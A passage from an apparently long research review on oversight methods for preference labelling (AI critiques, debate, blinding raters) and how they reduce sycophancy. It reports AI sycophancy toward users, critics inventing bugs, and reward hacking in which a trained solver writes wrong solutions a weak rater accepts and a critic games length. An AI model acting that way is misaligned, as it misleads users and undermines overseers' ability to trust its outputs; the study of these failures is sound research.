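where raising λ favours longer critiques. They could choose any balance between missed bugs and false alarms, but did not know which balance would produce the best preference labels.

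Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft critique often kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added new ones. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that a second contractor preferred the joint critiques to those of an unaided person more than 60% of the time.

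The result most relevant to agreement bias comes from ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

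This suggests that a critique can reverse an approval that a second opinion alone would usually uphold. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and these were likely worse than average. Some of the second raters may also have accepted false criticisms.

McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on critique-assisted labels because a proper comparison would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics might replace some human biases with new, consistent ones. Consistent biases matter because a reward model will learn a mistake that every rater makes, whereas scattered mistakes can average out over many labels.

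### How much critiques improve a judgement

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave workers exam questions that were too hard for most of them and measured their accuracy against known answers. One group answered alone, and a second saw two answers from an AI model before giving their own. A third group also saw two AI critiques, each comparing the two answers, and a fourth saw critiques of those critiques as well.

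| Questions and AI model | Alone | With two AI answers | Critiques added | Critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Maths, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |

The critiques raised accuracy each time, but by very different amounts. In maths, the gain with the larger model was one extra correct answer in 64. Accuracy fell when workers also had to read the second layer, perhaps because there was too much to read.

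Critiques written by people produced similar gains, about 2 to 8 points on five kinds of exam question. But a worker who sees two answers and two critiques draws on several people's effort. When Wen and colleagues compared these results with a majority vote that used the same total effort, the advantage shrank to 0 to 4 points. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do nearly as well by hiring more raters, at least where their mistakes are independent. A good critique can help more when many raters share a misconception, because their mistakes are then not independent.

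### Over-reliance on critiques

The protocol depends on raters rejecting bad critiques. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues studied this in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), at a company that makes video adverts with AI. AI models flagged possible defects in each scene, such as a suitcase wheel in the wrong place, and five reviewers accepted or rejected every finding. They accepted 75% of the findings about products. In a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing any AI findings, only 26 of the 56 scenes the AI flagged were defective, a precision of 0.46.

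Agarwaal and colleagues explain why the two figures need not conflict, although they seem to show that the reviewers accepted many false findings. A flag is more likely to be right when defects are common, and defects were probably more common in the reviewed adverts, where the AI flagged 70% of scenes, compared with 47% in the separate set. A rough calculation supports this. In the separate set, the AI flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes and 30 of 91 sound ones. If it was equally accurate on the reviewed adverts, a flag rate of 70% implies that about 65% of the scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were right. Reviewers who accepted 75% of the flags would then have been slightly too cautious.

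A second experiment is harder to reconcile with that. Two reviewers judged 60 of the same adverts with the findings hidden, and marked the product wrong in 26% of scenes on average. With the findings visible, the majority of reviewers had marked it wrong in 58%. One person reviewed these adverts both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings visible and 19% with them hidden. If 26% was the true rate of defects, at most about 38% of the flagged scenes could have been defective.

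So either the unaided reviewers missed most of the defects, the aided reviewers accepted many false findings, or both. Unaided reviewers do seem to have missed some. The person who reviewed both with and without the AI's help marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 unaided adverts but only 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. Rushing is only part of the explanation at most, because unaided reviews of at least 4.1 minutes still marked only 35% of scenes, against 65% for the aided majority on the same adverts. The aided reviewers did not accept every finding, and rejected 153 of the AI's 187 pronunciation flags.

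Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the acceptance was over-trust, because they had no independent labels for the reviewed adverts. A developer using critiques could avoid this problem by having careful people label a random sample from the same batch without seeing the critiques.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had independent labels in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked crowdworkers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and concentrated on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Workers who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when its overall verdict was right, compared with 71% unaided. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided workers. The overall improvement was not statistically significant.

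The over-reliance was clear only when workers saw the overall verdict together with the fact-checker's reasoning or its confidence. A critique that describes a flaw without saying which answer is better may therefore be safer, though reasoning without a verdict did not significantly improve accuracy either. Advice that helps beginners can also apparently mislead more experienced raters. In a later round, workers' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%, and showing them the reasoning with verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate on the difficult sentences.

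Checking an AI's claims online does not reliably solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers researched GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Half of them also received questions, written by GPT-4, whose answers would help test its argument. This guidance brought no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

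Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Their success on factual questions may have come largely from answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the AI. This strategy can produce accurate labels while the AI is mostly right, but raters who follow it provide no check on the critic when they don't know the answer themselves, which is when a check is needed.

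*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors uncorrected when checking tables that an AI had already labelled. The accuracy of the AI's labels on the first three screens did not affect how annotators treated the next seven, so showing raters a few of a critic's mistakes at the start may not make them more careful.

Shared critiques can also make raters look more reliable than they are. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a tiny pilot in which four people rated a research submission using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people cannot establish much, but we would expect a narrower spread if everyone relied on one critique. Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good labels, but here the raters may have agreed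 only because they had all read the same critique.

### When the critic shares the false belief

A critic can make the same mistakes as the raters. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs on critiques from the same pool of people it later assisted, and note that it was unlikely to write a criticism that none of them would have written. If most of those people believed that muscle turns into fat, the critic might miss the error in the false reply and criticize the correct one. A rater who was unsure, or even right, could then switch to the wrong label. Training a critic to catch planted misconceptions, as CriticGPT was trained to catch planted bugs, might help, provided the people planting them knew the truth.

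The critic may also side with the user. Sharma and colleagues asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. Newer models may be less easily swayed than the 2023 models tested, but the result is a good reason to remove the user's opinion from the prompt before the critic reads it. The answers need checking too, because a reply that begins "You're right" reveals the opinion. The study did not test whether hiding users' opinions from a critic improves raters' labels.

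Criticising both answers is another safeguard. If the critic attacks only one, the rater can guess which answer it rates lower, and a mistaken critic will then steer the label. The critic should give both answers the same number of criticisms, or at least the same effort, and mark serious errors so that a trivial complaint about the correct answer does not cancel a real one about the false answer. Wen and colleagues used critiques that discussed both answers in their exam experiments, but did not compare them with one-sided critiques. Debate goes further by having two AI advisers argue for opposite answers.

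Raters can also record a preference before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance, although that work did not concern preference labels. This is clearly not a complete solution, since the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues gave their own estimates before seeing GPT-4's answers and still became more confident in its mistakes. Both groups gave estimates first, so the study cannot show whether doing so helped.

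Recording both judgements also lets a developer measure what the critiques change. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 mixed pairs with known correct answers, the user is right in half. Raters initially choose correctly in 450 of the 500 pairs where the user is right and 300 of the 500 where the user is wrong, an agreement gap of 30 percentage points. After reading the critiques, they correct 80 labels and change 20 from right to wrong where the user is wrong, and correct 10 and change 30 from right to wrong where the user is right. Label accuracy rises from 75% to 79%, and the gap falls to 14 points. The human experiments on critiques described here did not vary a user's stated opinion, so they cannot provide real figures for this calculation.

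## Showing raters both sides of the argument

Raters who depend on a single critic can repeat its mistakes. In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers, and each tries to show the rater the other's errors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

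Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer. In most experiments, they assign the consultant the correct answer half the time, without telling the rater when. A rater who reads a persuasive sycophantic answer without a counterargument is in much the same position as one whose consultant is defending a wrong answer.

Some of these experiments record what raters believe before showing them any arguments, which makes them good evidence on self-agreement.

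### Why opposing arguments might help

People who hold a view tend to notice evidence for it and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier research in which explicitly considering the alternative reduced this bias. A debate shows the alternative to raters who would not have considered it on their own.

As a simple model, suppose that a good argument for the truth multiplies a rater's odds on the truth by 6, and a good argument for the falsehood divides them by 4. The table gives the probability that the rater then assigns to the truth.

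| Arguments the rater reads | Rater starts 80% sure of the falsehood | Rater starts 80% sure of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| For the truth only | 60% | 96% |
| For the falsehood only | 6% | 50% |
| Both | 27% | 86% |

One-sided advice strongly shifts raters towards the side it supports. When raters read both arguments, most of the effect cancels out, leaving a small shift towards the truth. This shift is enough to protect a correct belief, but not to overturn a false one that the rater holds firmly. With these numbers, reading both arguments changes the label only if the rater starts out less than 60% sure of the false belief.

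### Early experiments

The first tests with people showed no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Raters who had not read the whole text did no better with the arguments than without them. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

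Results improved when debaters had information that raters lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could read a text hidden from the raters, and debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. Judgements became more accurate as debaters grew more skilled, but less accurate as consultants did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters that could quote from a hidden story, and software checked that each quotation was real. People chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct.

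*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to maths, coding and logic, using AI models in place of human raters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. But on tasks where the debaters had no information that the rater lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the AI rater answer the question directly.

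Much of the benefit may come from seeing two cases, even if the advisers don't respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which an AI rater reads two independent one-sided cases. On easy questions, accuracy was 82.5% with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with one consultant. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%.

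Recchia and colleagues tried something similar with 192 people, who each answered four difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban. Everyone gave a first answer, questioned a chatbot and then answered again. The researchers picked the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the chatbot. This group's final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the chatbot's answer, and an exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate when it was wrong. However, their stated confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

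### Raters with opposing views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. In each session, a participant judged whether a claim was true and rated their confidence. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The participant then read three rounds of argument from one or two GPT-4o advisers, responded after each round, and judged the claim again. The advisers could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking the claims against scientific articles.

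There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

| Raters | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream raters but only 4.7 points among sceptics, and the smaller advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The sceptics also started out nearly as accurate as the mainstream raters. A rater's general view about masks does not determine their answer on whether cloth masks are worse than surgical ones, so comparing the two groups is a weak test of self-agreement.

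A rater's own first answer to the claim is a better measure of belief. Rahman and colleagues sorted the consultancy sessions by whether that answer was right and which side the consultant took:

| Rater's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The truth | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The falsehood | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The truth | 83 | 74.7% |
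| Wrong | The falsehood | 90 | 18.9% |

The last row comes closest to the case of a rater who shares a user's misconception and reads a sycophantic answer that argues for it. Fewer than one in five of these raters corrected their error. One-sided advice can also create errors. In the second row, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer persuaded about half the raters who were right at first. In Rahman and colleagues' figures, raters switched to the consultant's side in about 60% of the sessions that began with a disagreement. This suggests that persuasion was more common than resistance, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that raters frequently resist a consultant who disagrees with them.

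Consultancy did badly here partly because half the consultants were wrong. Across all sessions, final accuracy was about 84% when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If raters trusted every consultant equally, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more accurate judgements than debate did. Debate is more useful when a developer cannot assume that the consultant is usually right, as with prompts that tend to produce sycophantic answers.

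The order of the sessions weakens the comparison. Everyone did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. First answers were similarly accurate in both phases, so the selected group does not seem to have known much more about COVID-19. But practice and greater care could explain some of the improvement after debate.

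Rahman and colleagues' results also fit the prediction that debate will be less effective against firm beliefs. Among raters who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence, and 33.3% of those with high confidence.

### Raters with false beliefs about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They collected 507 human judgements across five experiments. Each person took part in only one session, which avoids practice effects from earlier sessions.

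Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half held the false belief. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The participant then chose again. Neither debater knew what the participant believed.

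Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Guessing again is unlikely to be the main reason the debate group improved, though it may have contributed because the group started below the 50% that guessing would achieve. At first, 54 people were wrong and 38 were right, so random switching would have produced only slightly more corrections than new errors. Instead, 19 people switched from wrong to right and four switched the other way.

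Because Carro and colleagues recorded general beliefs separately, their results give a direct estimate of the agreement gap due to self-agreement:

| Protocol | Accuracy, true general belief | Accuracy, false general belief | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 61.7% | 20.0% | 42 points |
| After debate | 70.2% | 44.4% | 26 points |
| Before consultancy | 60.4% | 37.5% | 23 points |
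| After consultancy | 58.3% | 34.4% | 24 points |

Debate narrowed the gap by raising accuracy most among raters with a false general belief, but they still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and neither group's improvement after debate was statistically significant by itself.

Both studies also show where debate's advantage over consultancy comes from. The percentages below are derived from the published results and, for Rahman and colleagues, cover only mainstream raters.

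| Study and protocol | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 42% | 64% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43% | 87% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 56% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 89% |

Debate corrected about as many wrong answers as consultancy did, or slightly fewer. Its main benefit was that it seldom led raters to abandon right answers. It will therefore probably have only a moderate effect for developers who want to correct misconceptions as well as avoid adding to them. The sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' study showed similar patterns of switching under both protocols.

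Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction would carry over to a related question. For example, after the debate about supersonic flights in the 1970s, some participants judged whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one. The researchers suggest that the benefit transferred, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But accuracy on the related question was not significantly above chance, with a plausible range of 49% to 67%.

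### Combining raters, and using AI raters

After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and took a vote within each group. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident votes counted for more, so that one very sure person could outvote two unsure ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The same people improved by 13 percentage points as individuals, so voting increased the benefit of debate.

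The weighting contributed very little, since the difference between 65.3% and 62.5% is only two groups out of 72 (47 correct versus 45). Voting also cannot fix an error that most of the group shares. When the majority started with the false general belief, weighted voting was right only 44.4% of the time, even after the debate. Discussion was no better, as accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63% when people talked to each other after reading the debate.

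AI raters gained much less than people did. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models could often answer correctly without a debate, so a debate could help them less and could still mislead them.

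The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may reflect which instruction each model followed. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI raters. When they gave GPT-4o the background and beliefs of their human participants, it reached 78.5% accuracy after debate. Developers should test each AI rater before using debate with it.

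### From a verdict to a preference label

In these experiments, raters decided which of two statements was true or whether a single claim was true. Turning these verdicts into preference labels for pairs of whole answers requires some changes to the protocol.

For a mixed pair, the developer can identify the factual claim on which the answers disagree, have one adviser argue each side, and prefer the answer whose claim the rater accepts. The advisers should argue about the claim itself, such as whether muscle turns into fat, rather than which answer is better, because the adviser defending the sycophantic answer could otherwise win by pointing out how supportive it is. The rater also needs to be told how much accuracy counts, because someone who accepts the correction may still side with the user. The human experiments did not include a user with a stated opinion, so they provide no evidence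 on whether debate makes raters less likely to side with the user.

Many answers make several claims and may be right about the main point but wrong about an important detail. The developer then has to hold several debates or decide which claim matters most. Debate, like reference answers, helps little when both answers are accurate or the user wants advice on a matter of taste.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a format that is easier to turn into labels. One AI model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model marked the answer correct or incorrect. If one answer in a pair is marked correct and the other incorrect, the preference label follows directly. The baseline was a consultant that chose its own answer, which is a fairer comparison than making it defend a wrong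 answer half the time. In three of five model pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the weaker model accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the weaker model rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the weaker model at spotting wrong answers, and debate did not help. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from the single critique.

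Advisers trained on the rater's verdicts may also learn to exploit the rater. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI model as the rater. The rater gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share in favour, and the critic's was the share against. In early runs, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, and accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training on the known correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the rater accepted.

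*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI rater favoured whichever debater spoke second, so both advisers should write each round at the same time. The study also found that models allowed to choose a side tended to pick the one that suited a description of the rater. Developers should therefore assign the sides and not tell the advisers what the rater believes.

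Debate can make labels worse if raters are already accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, it corrected 35% of wrong first answers and preserved 89% of right ones. At those rates, raters who start at 60% accuracy finish at about 67%, but raters who start at 90% finish at about 84%. Debate lowers accuracy once raters start above about 77%, and the figures for Rahman and colleagues' mainstream raters give almost the same threshold. The true threshold is probably higher, because people tend to be surer of their answers to easy questions and harder to talk out of them.

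Debates take 11 minutes a session, so a developer would want to save them for difficult prompts. The developer could collect ordinary labels first and hold a debate only when raters disagree or report low confidence. To catch misconceptions that nearly all raters share, the developer would also have to hold debates on a random sample of the pairs on which raters confidently agreed.

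## Hiding the user's opinion and identity from the rater

Reference answers, critiques and debates help raters find out what is true, but they help much less when raters side with a user even though they know the user is wrong. Hiding the user's opinion addresses this problem directly, because raters can't side with an opinion they haven't seen.

Hiding the user's opinion prevents raters from favouring agreement with users on both sides of an issue, whatever the raters' motives and whether or not they are aware of them. Suppose two users ask the same question, and one thinks the answer is yes while the other thinks it is no. If the developer removes both opinions, raters see the same task both times. Let s be the log-odds that they choose a particular "yes" answer over a particular "no" answer. The log-odds that they choose the answer that agrees with the user are then s for the first user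 and −s for the second, which average to zero. With ordinary labels, as Shapira and colleagues point out, agreement can have the advantage for both users, so a reward model can learn to favour agreement even from data that covers both sides of an issue.

People mostly can't set aside what they know, so hiding the user's opinion from raters is more reliable than telling them to ignore it, though it costs more. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research on hindsight bias, in which people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it. The bias persists even when researchers warn people about it or pay them to overcome it.

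### How to produce a blind label

A blind protocol has six steps:

1. Find everything in the prompt that reveals what the user believes or who the user is, including leading questions and claims of expertise.
2. Rewrite the prompt as a neutral question, keeping any facts that affect the right answer.
3. Check that a good answer to the new question would also answer the original one.
4. Cut phrases such as "You're right" from the answers.
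5. Collect a label from a rater who has not seen the original prompt.
6. Attach the label to the original prompt and the original answers.

Suppose a personal trainer asks about muscle and fat:

| | Original | What the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Question | I've been a personal trainer for 12 years, and I warn clients that their muscle will turn into fat if they stop lifting. How long does that take? | Does muscle turn into fat when someone stops lifting weights? If so, how long does it take? |
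| First answer | You're right to warn them. Muscle starts turning into fat after about three weeks without training. | Muscle starts turning into fat after about three weeks without training. |
| Second answer | I'd stop telling clients that. Muscle can't turn into fat. It shrinks, and people may gain fat at the same time. | Muscle can't turn into fat. It shrinks, and people may gain fat at the same time. |

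The trainer's question assumes the false belief, so deleting the first sentence and keeping "How long does that take?" would still reveal it. The rewritten question has to be whether the change happens at all. It also has to leave out the trainer's job, because a rater might defer to an expert. A rater who knows the facts will then choose the second answer.

Attaching the label to the original prompt matters because a reward model trained only on neutral questions would get no examples of how to treat a user with an opinion. From the original prompt, the model learns to score the correction higher even when an experienced trainer states the opposite.

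AI models could do the rewriting, but someone needs to check their work. Christian and Mazor let two models send edited prompts to fresh copies of themselves and instructed them to disregard a person's race and gender. GPT-4.1's edited prompts never stated either one, but 18% to 33% of them, depending on the instruction, still contained pronouns that revealed gender. The models also sometimes left out the question.

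The developer can test for leaks by asking some raters to guess what the user believed. On yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of users on each side, raters should guess correctly about half the time. If they are right 70% of the time, the question or the answers still reveal the opinion.

If the rater is an AI model, the grammatical form of the rewrite may also matter. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) studied how prompt framing affects sycophancy. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, they tested 440 prompt variations and found that rephrasing statements as questions reduced agreement bias by 24%. The models were answering users, not rating answers, but the result favours rewriting the user's claim as a question over restating it in neutral words.

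### What raters lose

Blinding can produce a dangerous label if it removes a fact that determines the right answer. Suppose a user writes that she is 30 weeks pregnant and sure that ibuprofen is fine for her headache. If the developer removes the pregnancy as an identity cue, the rater sees only a question about ibuprofen for a headache and will probably prefer the answer that says it is fine. The developer then attaches that label to the original prompt and rewards the assistant for endorsing a harmful belief. The prompt shown to the rater should still mention that she is pregnant and omit only that she is sure ibuprofen is fine.

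A useful rule is to keep any detail that would change the right answer if it were different. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a similar rule at some crime laboratories, which withhold information that is not "task relevant", so a fingerprint examiner may see only the prints.

The rule is harder to apply when a detail affects which answer is more useful but not which is true. A nurse and a worried parent may need different answers to the same question about fever. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces some disagreements between raters to prompts that allow several valid interpretations, and others to answers that suit users with different backgrounds and goals. Removing context will create more disagreements of both kinds.

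Hiding the user's opinion also deprives raters of useful evidence when users are usually right. People who favor giving forensic examiners contextual information similarly argue that it makes examiners more accurate. But in preference labeling, the opinion misleads raters when the user is wrong, which is when a sycophantic answer is possible.

Raters also lose the context they need to judge tone. The instructions in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* told crowdworkers that helping someone in a difficult personal situation might involve showing empathy. A rater who sees only a neutral medical question can't judge whether an answer is kind to the grieving person who asked it. In the trainer example, the label rewards the slightly brusque "I'd stop telling clients that" even though the rater never saw those words.

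Sometimes the user wants the opinion itself judged, as when someone asks for comments on an essay. The rater has to read the essay, but doesn't need to know that the user wrote it. Christian and Mazor did this for disputes between two people. They kept both sides' accounts in full and replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side".

### Judging accuracy first and manner second

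A two-stage protocol recovers some of what blinding loses. The rater first sees the neutral question and the trimmed answers, and records which answer is more accurate. The developer then reveals the original prompt and the full answers, and the rater judges the manner of each answer, including whether it is considerate and suits the user.

Forensic scientists have a similar method called linear sequential unmasking. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI Laboratory made greater use of a linear approach after it mistakenly identified a man named Mayfield, an error in which circular reasoning played a part.

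The order matters because raters can't easily disregard a user's opinion or identity once they have seen it. In an experiment on race and gender, Christian and Mazor showed models a full description of a person, then a version without race and gender, and asked them to imagine that they had never seen the first. This request moved GPT-4.1's answers further from the ones it gave when it saw only the second version. The difference was 7.25 on the log-odds scale, compared with 3.85 when it received the full description and no special instructions.

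Revealing the user's opinion and identity can also undo the rater's first judgement. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 the verdict that a blind copy of itself had reached on a dispute. GPT-4.1 followed that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. A developer should therefore lock the first judgement unless the rater can name a fact about the user's situation that alters the right answer. Counting the changes that raters ask for is also useful. If many more of them favour the user than go against the user, raters are probably siding with the user.

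Bias can return through the ratings of manner too. Suppose a rater scores the correction 2 points higher for accuracy, then sees the prompt and scores the false answer that agrees with the user 3 points higher for manner because it is more supportive. If the developer adds the scores, the false answer gets the higher total. The developer can prevent this by using manner only to break ties in accuracy, but then a rude answer that is trivially more accurate will beat a considerate one.

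### Why blinding leaves self-agreement in place

A rater who believes that muscle turns into fat will choose the false answer even when the question is neutral. In the earlier notation, s favours the false answer, so the rater still chooses the answer that agrees with the user whenever the user shares the misconception. Blinding ensures only that the same rater would also choose the false answer if the user had been right.

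Even perfect blinding can leave an agreement gap, because users and raters share misconceptions. Suppose that blind raters choose correctly 90% of the time when their own belief is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Suppose also that they hold the right belief on 85% of the questions that users get right, but on only 60% of those that users get wrong. Label accuracy is then 81% when the user is right and 66% when the user is wrong, a gap of 15 points. The gap closes only if raters' mistakes are unrelated to users' mistakes.

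### Separating the rater from the author

Blinding is impossible in author-coupled labelling, where raters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, because they already know the opinions in those prompts. This setup should also produce the strongest bias towards answers that agree with the rater, because a user who sincerely states a misconception always believes it, while an independent rater is only as likely to believe it as people in general.

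With the same rates of 90% and 30%, author-coupled labels on sincerely stated misconceptions would be right 30% of the time. Labels from independent raters would be right 72% of the time if 30% of those raters share the misconception, but only 42% of the time if 80% share it. Separating the roles therefore does little about very common misconceptions.

Shapira and colleagues use this argument to support their conjecture that author-coupled labelling leads to more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent labelling. They did not test the conjecture, and there seems to be no published test of it. A good test would collect both kinds of label on the same prompts and answers, then train a reward model on each set.

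Independent labelling is already common. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five people independently judged each pair of answers. The project then kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. This removes careless outliers, but it could also remove correct judgements. If three of five raters share a misconception and the other two don't, the filter will probably keep the three who are wrong. Independent raters who see the original prompt can still side with the user, so separating the roles does not replace blinding.

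Having someone other than the user rate the answers loses information, because people know things about their own messages that others can't easily infer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported in their own posts with the emotions that other people and AI models saw in them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to only 0.45. Independent raters may therefore be poor judges of whether an answer responded well to the user's feelings.

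#### How Anthropic collected hh-rlhf

The best-known dataset in which raters compared answers to their own requests is hh-rlhf, which Sharma and colleagues analysed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe its crowdworkers as choosing answers as if they had written the requests, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes clear that they did write them. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and the helpfulness data contains about 118,000 comparisons in total.

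At one stage, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, so each worker's personal beliefs influenced about 4% of it on average. Anthropic chose its regular workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by label quality.

Not every message contained a sincere opinion. The suggested tasks included rewriting text and summarising documents, which may involve no belief to agree with. For the separate harmlessness task, Anthropic suggested nonsense questions, such as why it is important to put machine screws in pasta, and wanted the model to contradict them. Author-coupling does not cause self-agreement on such questions, because the author knows the premise is false.

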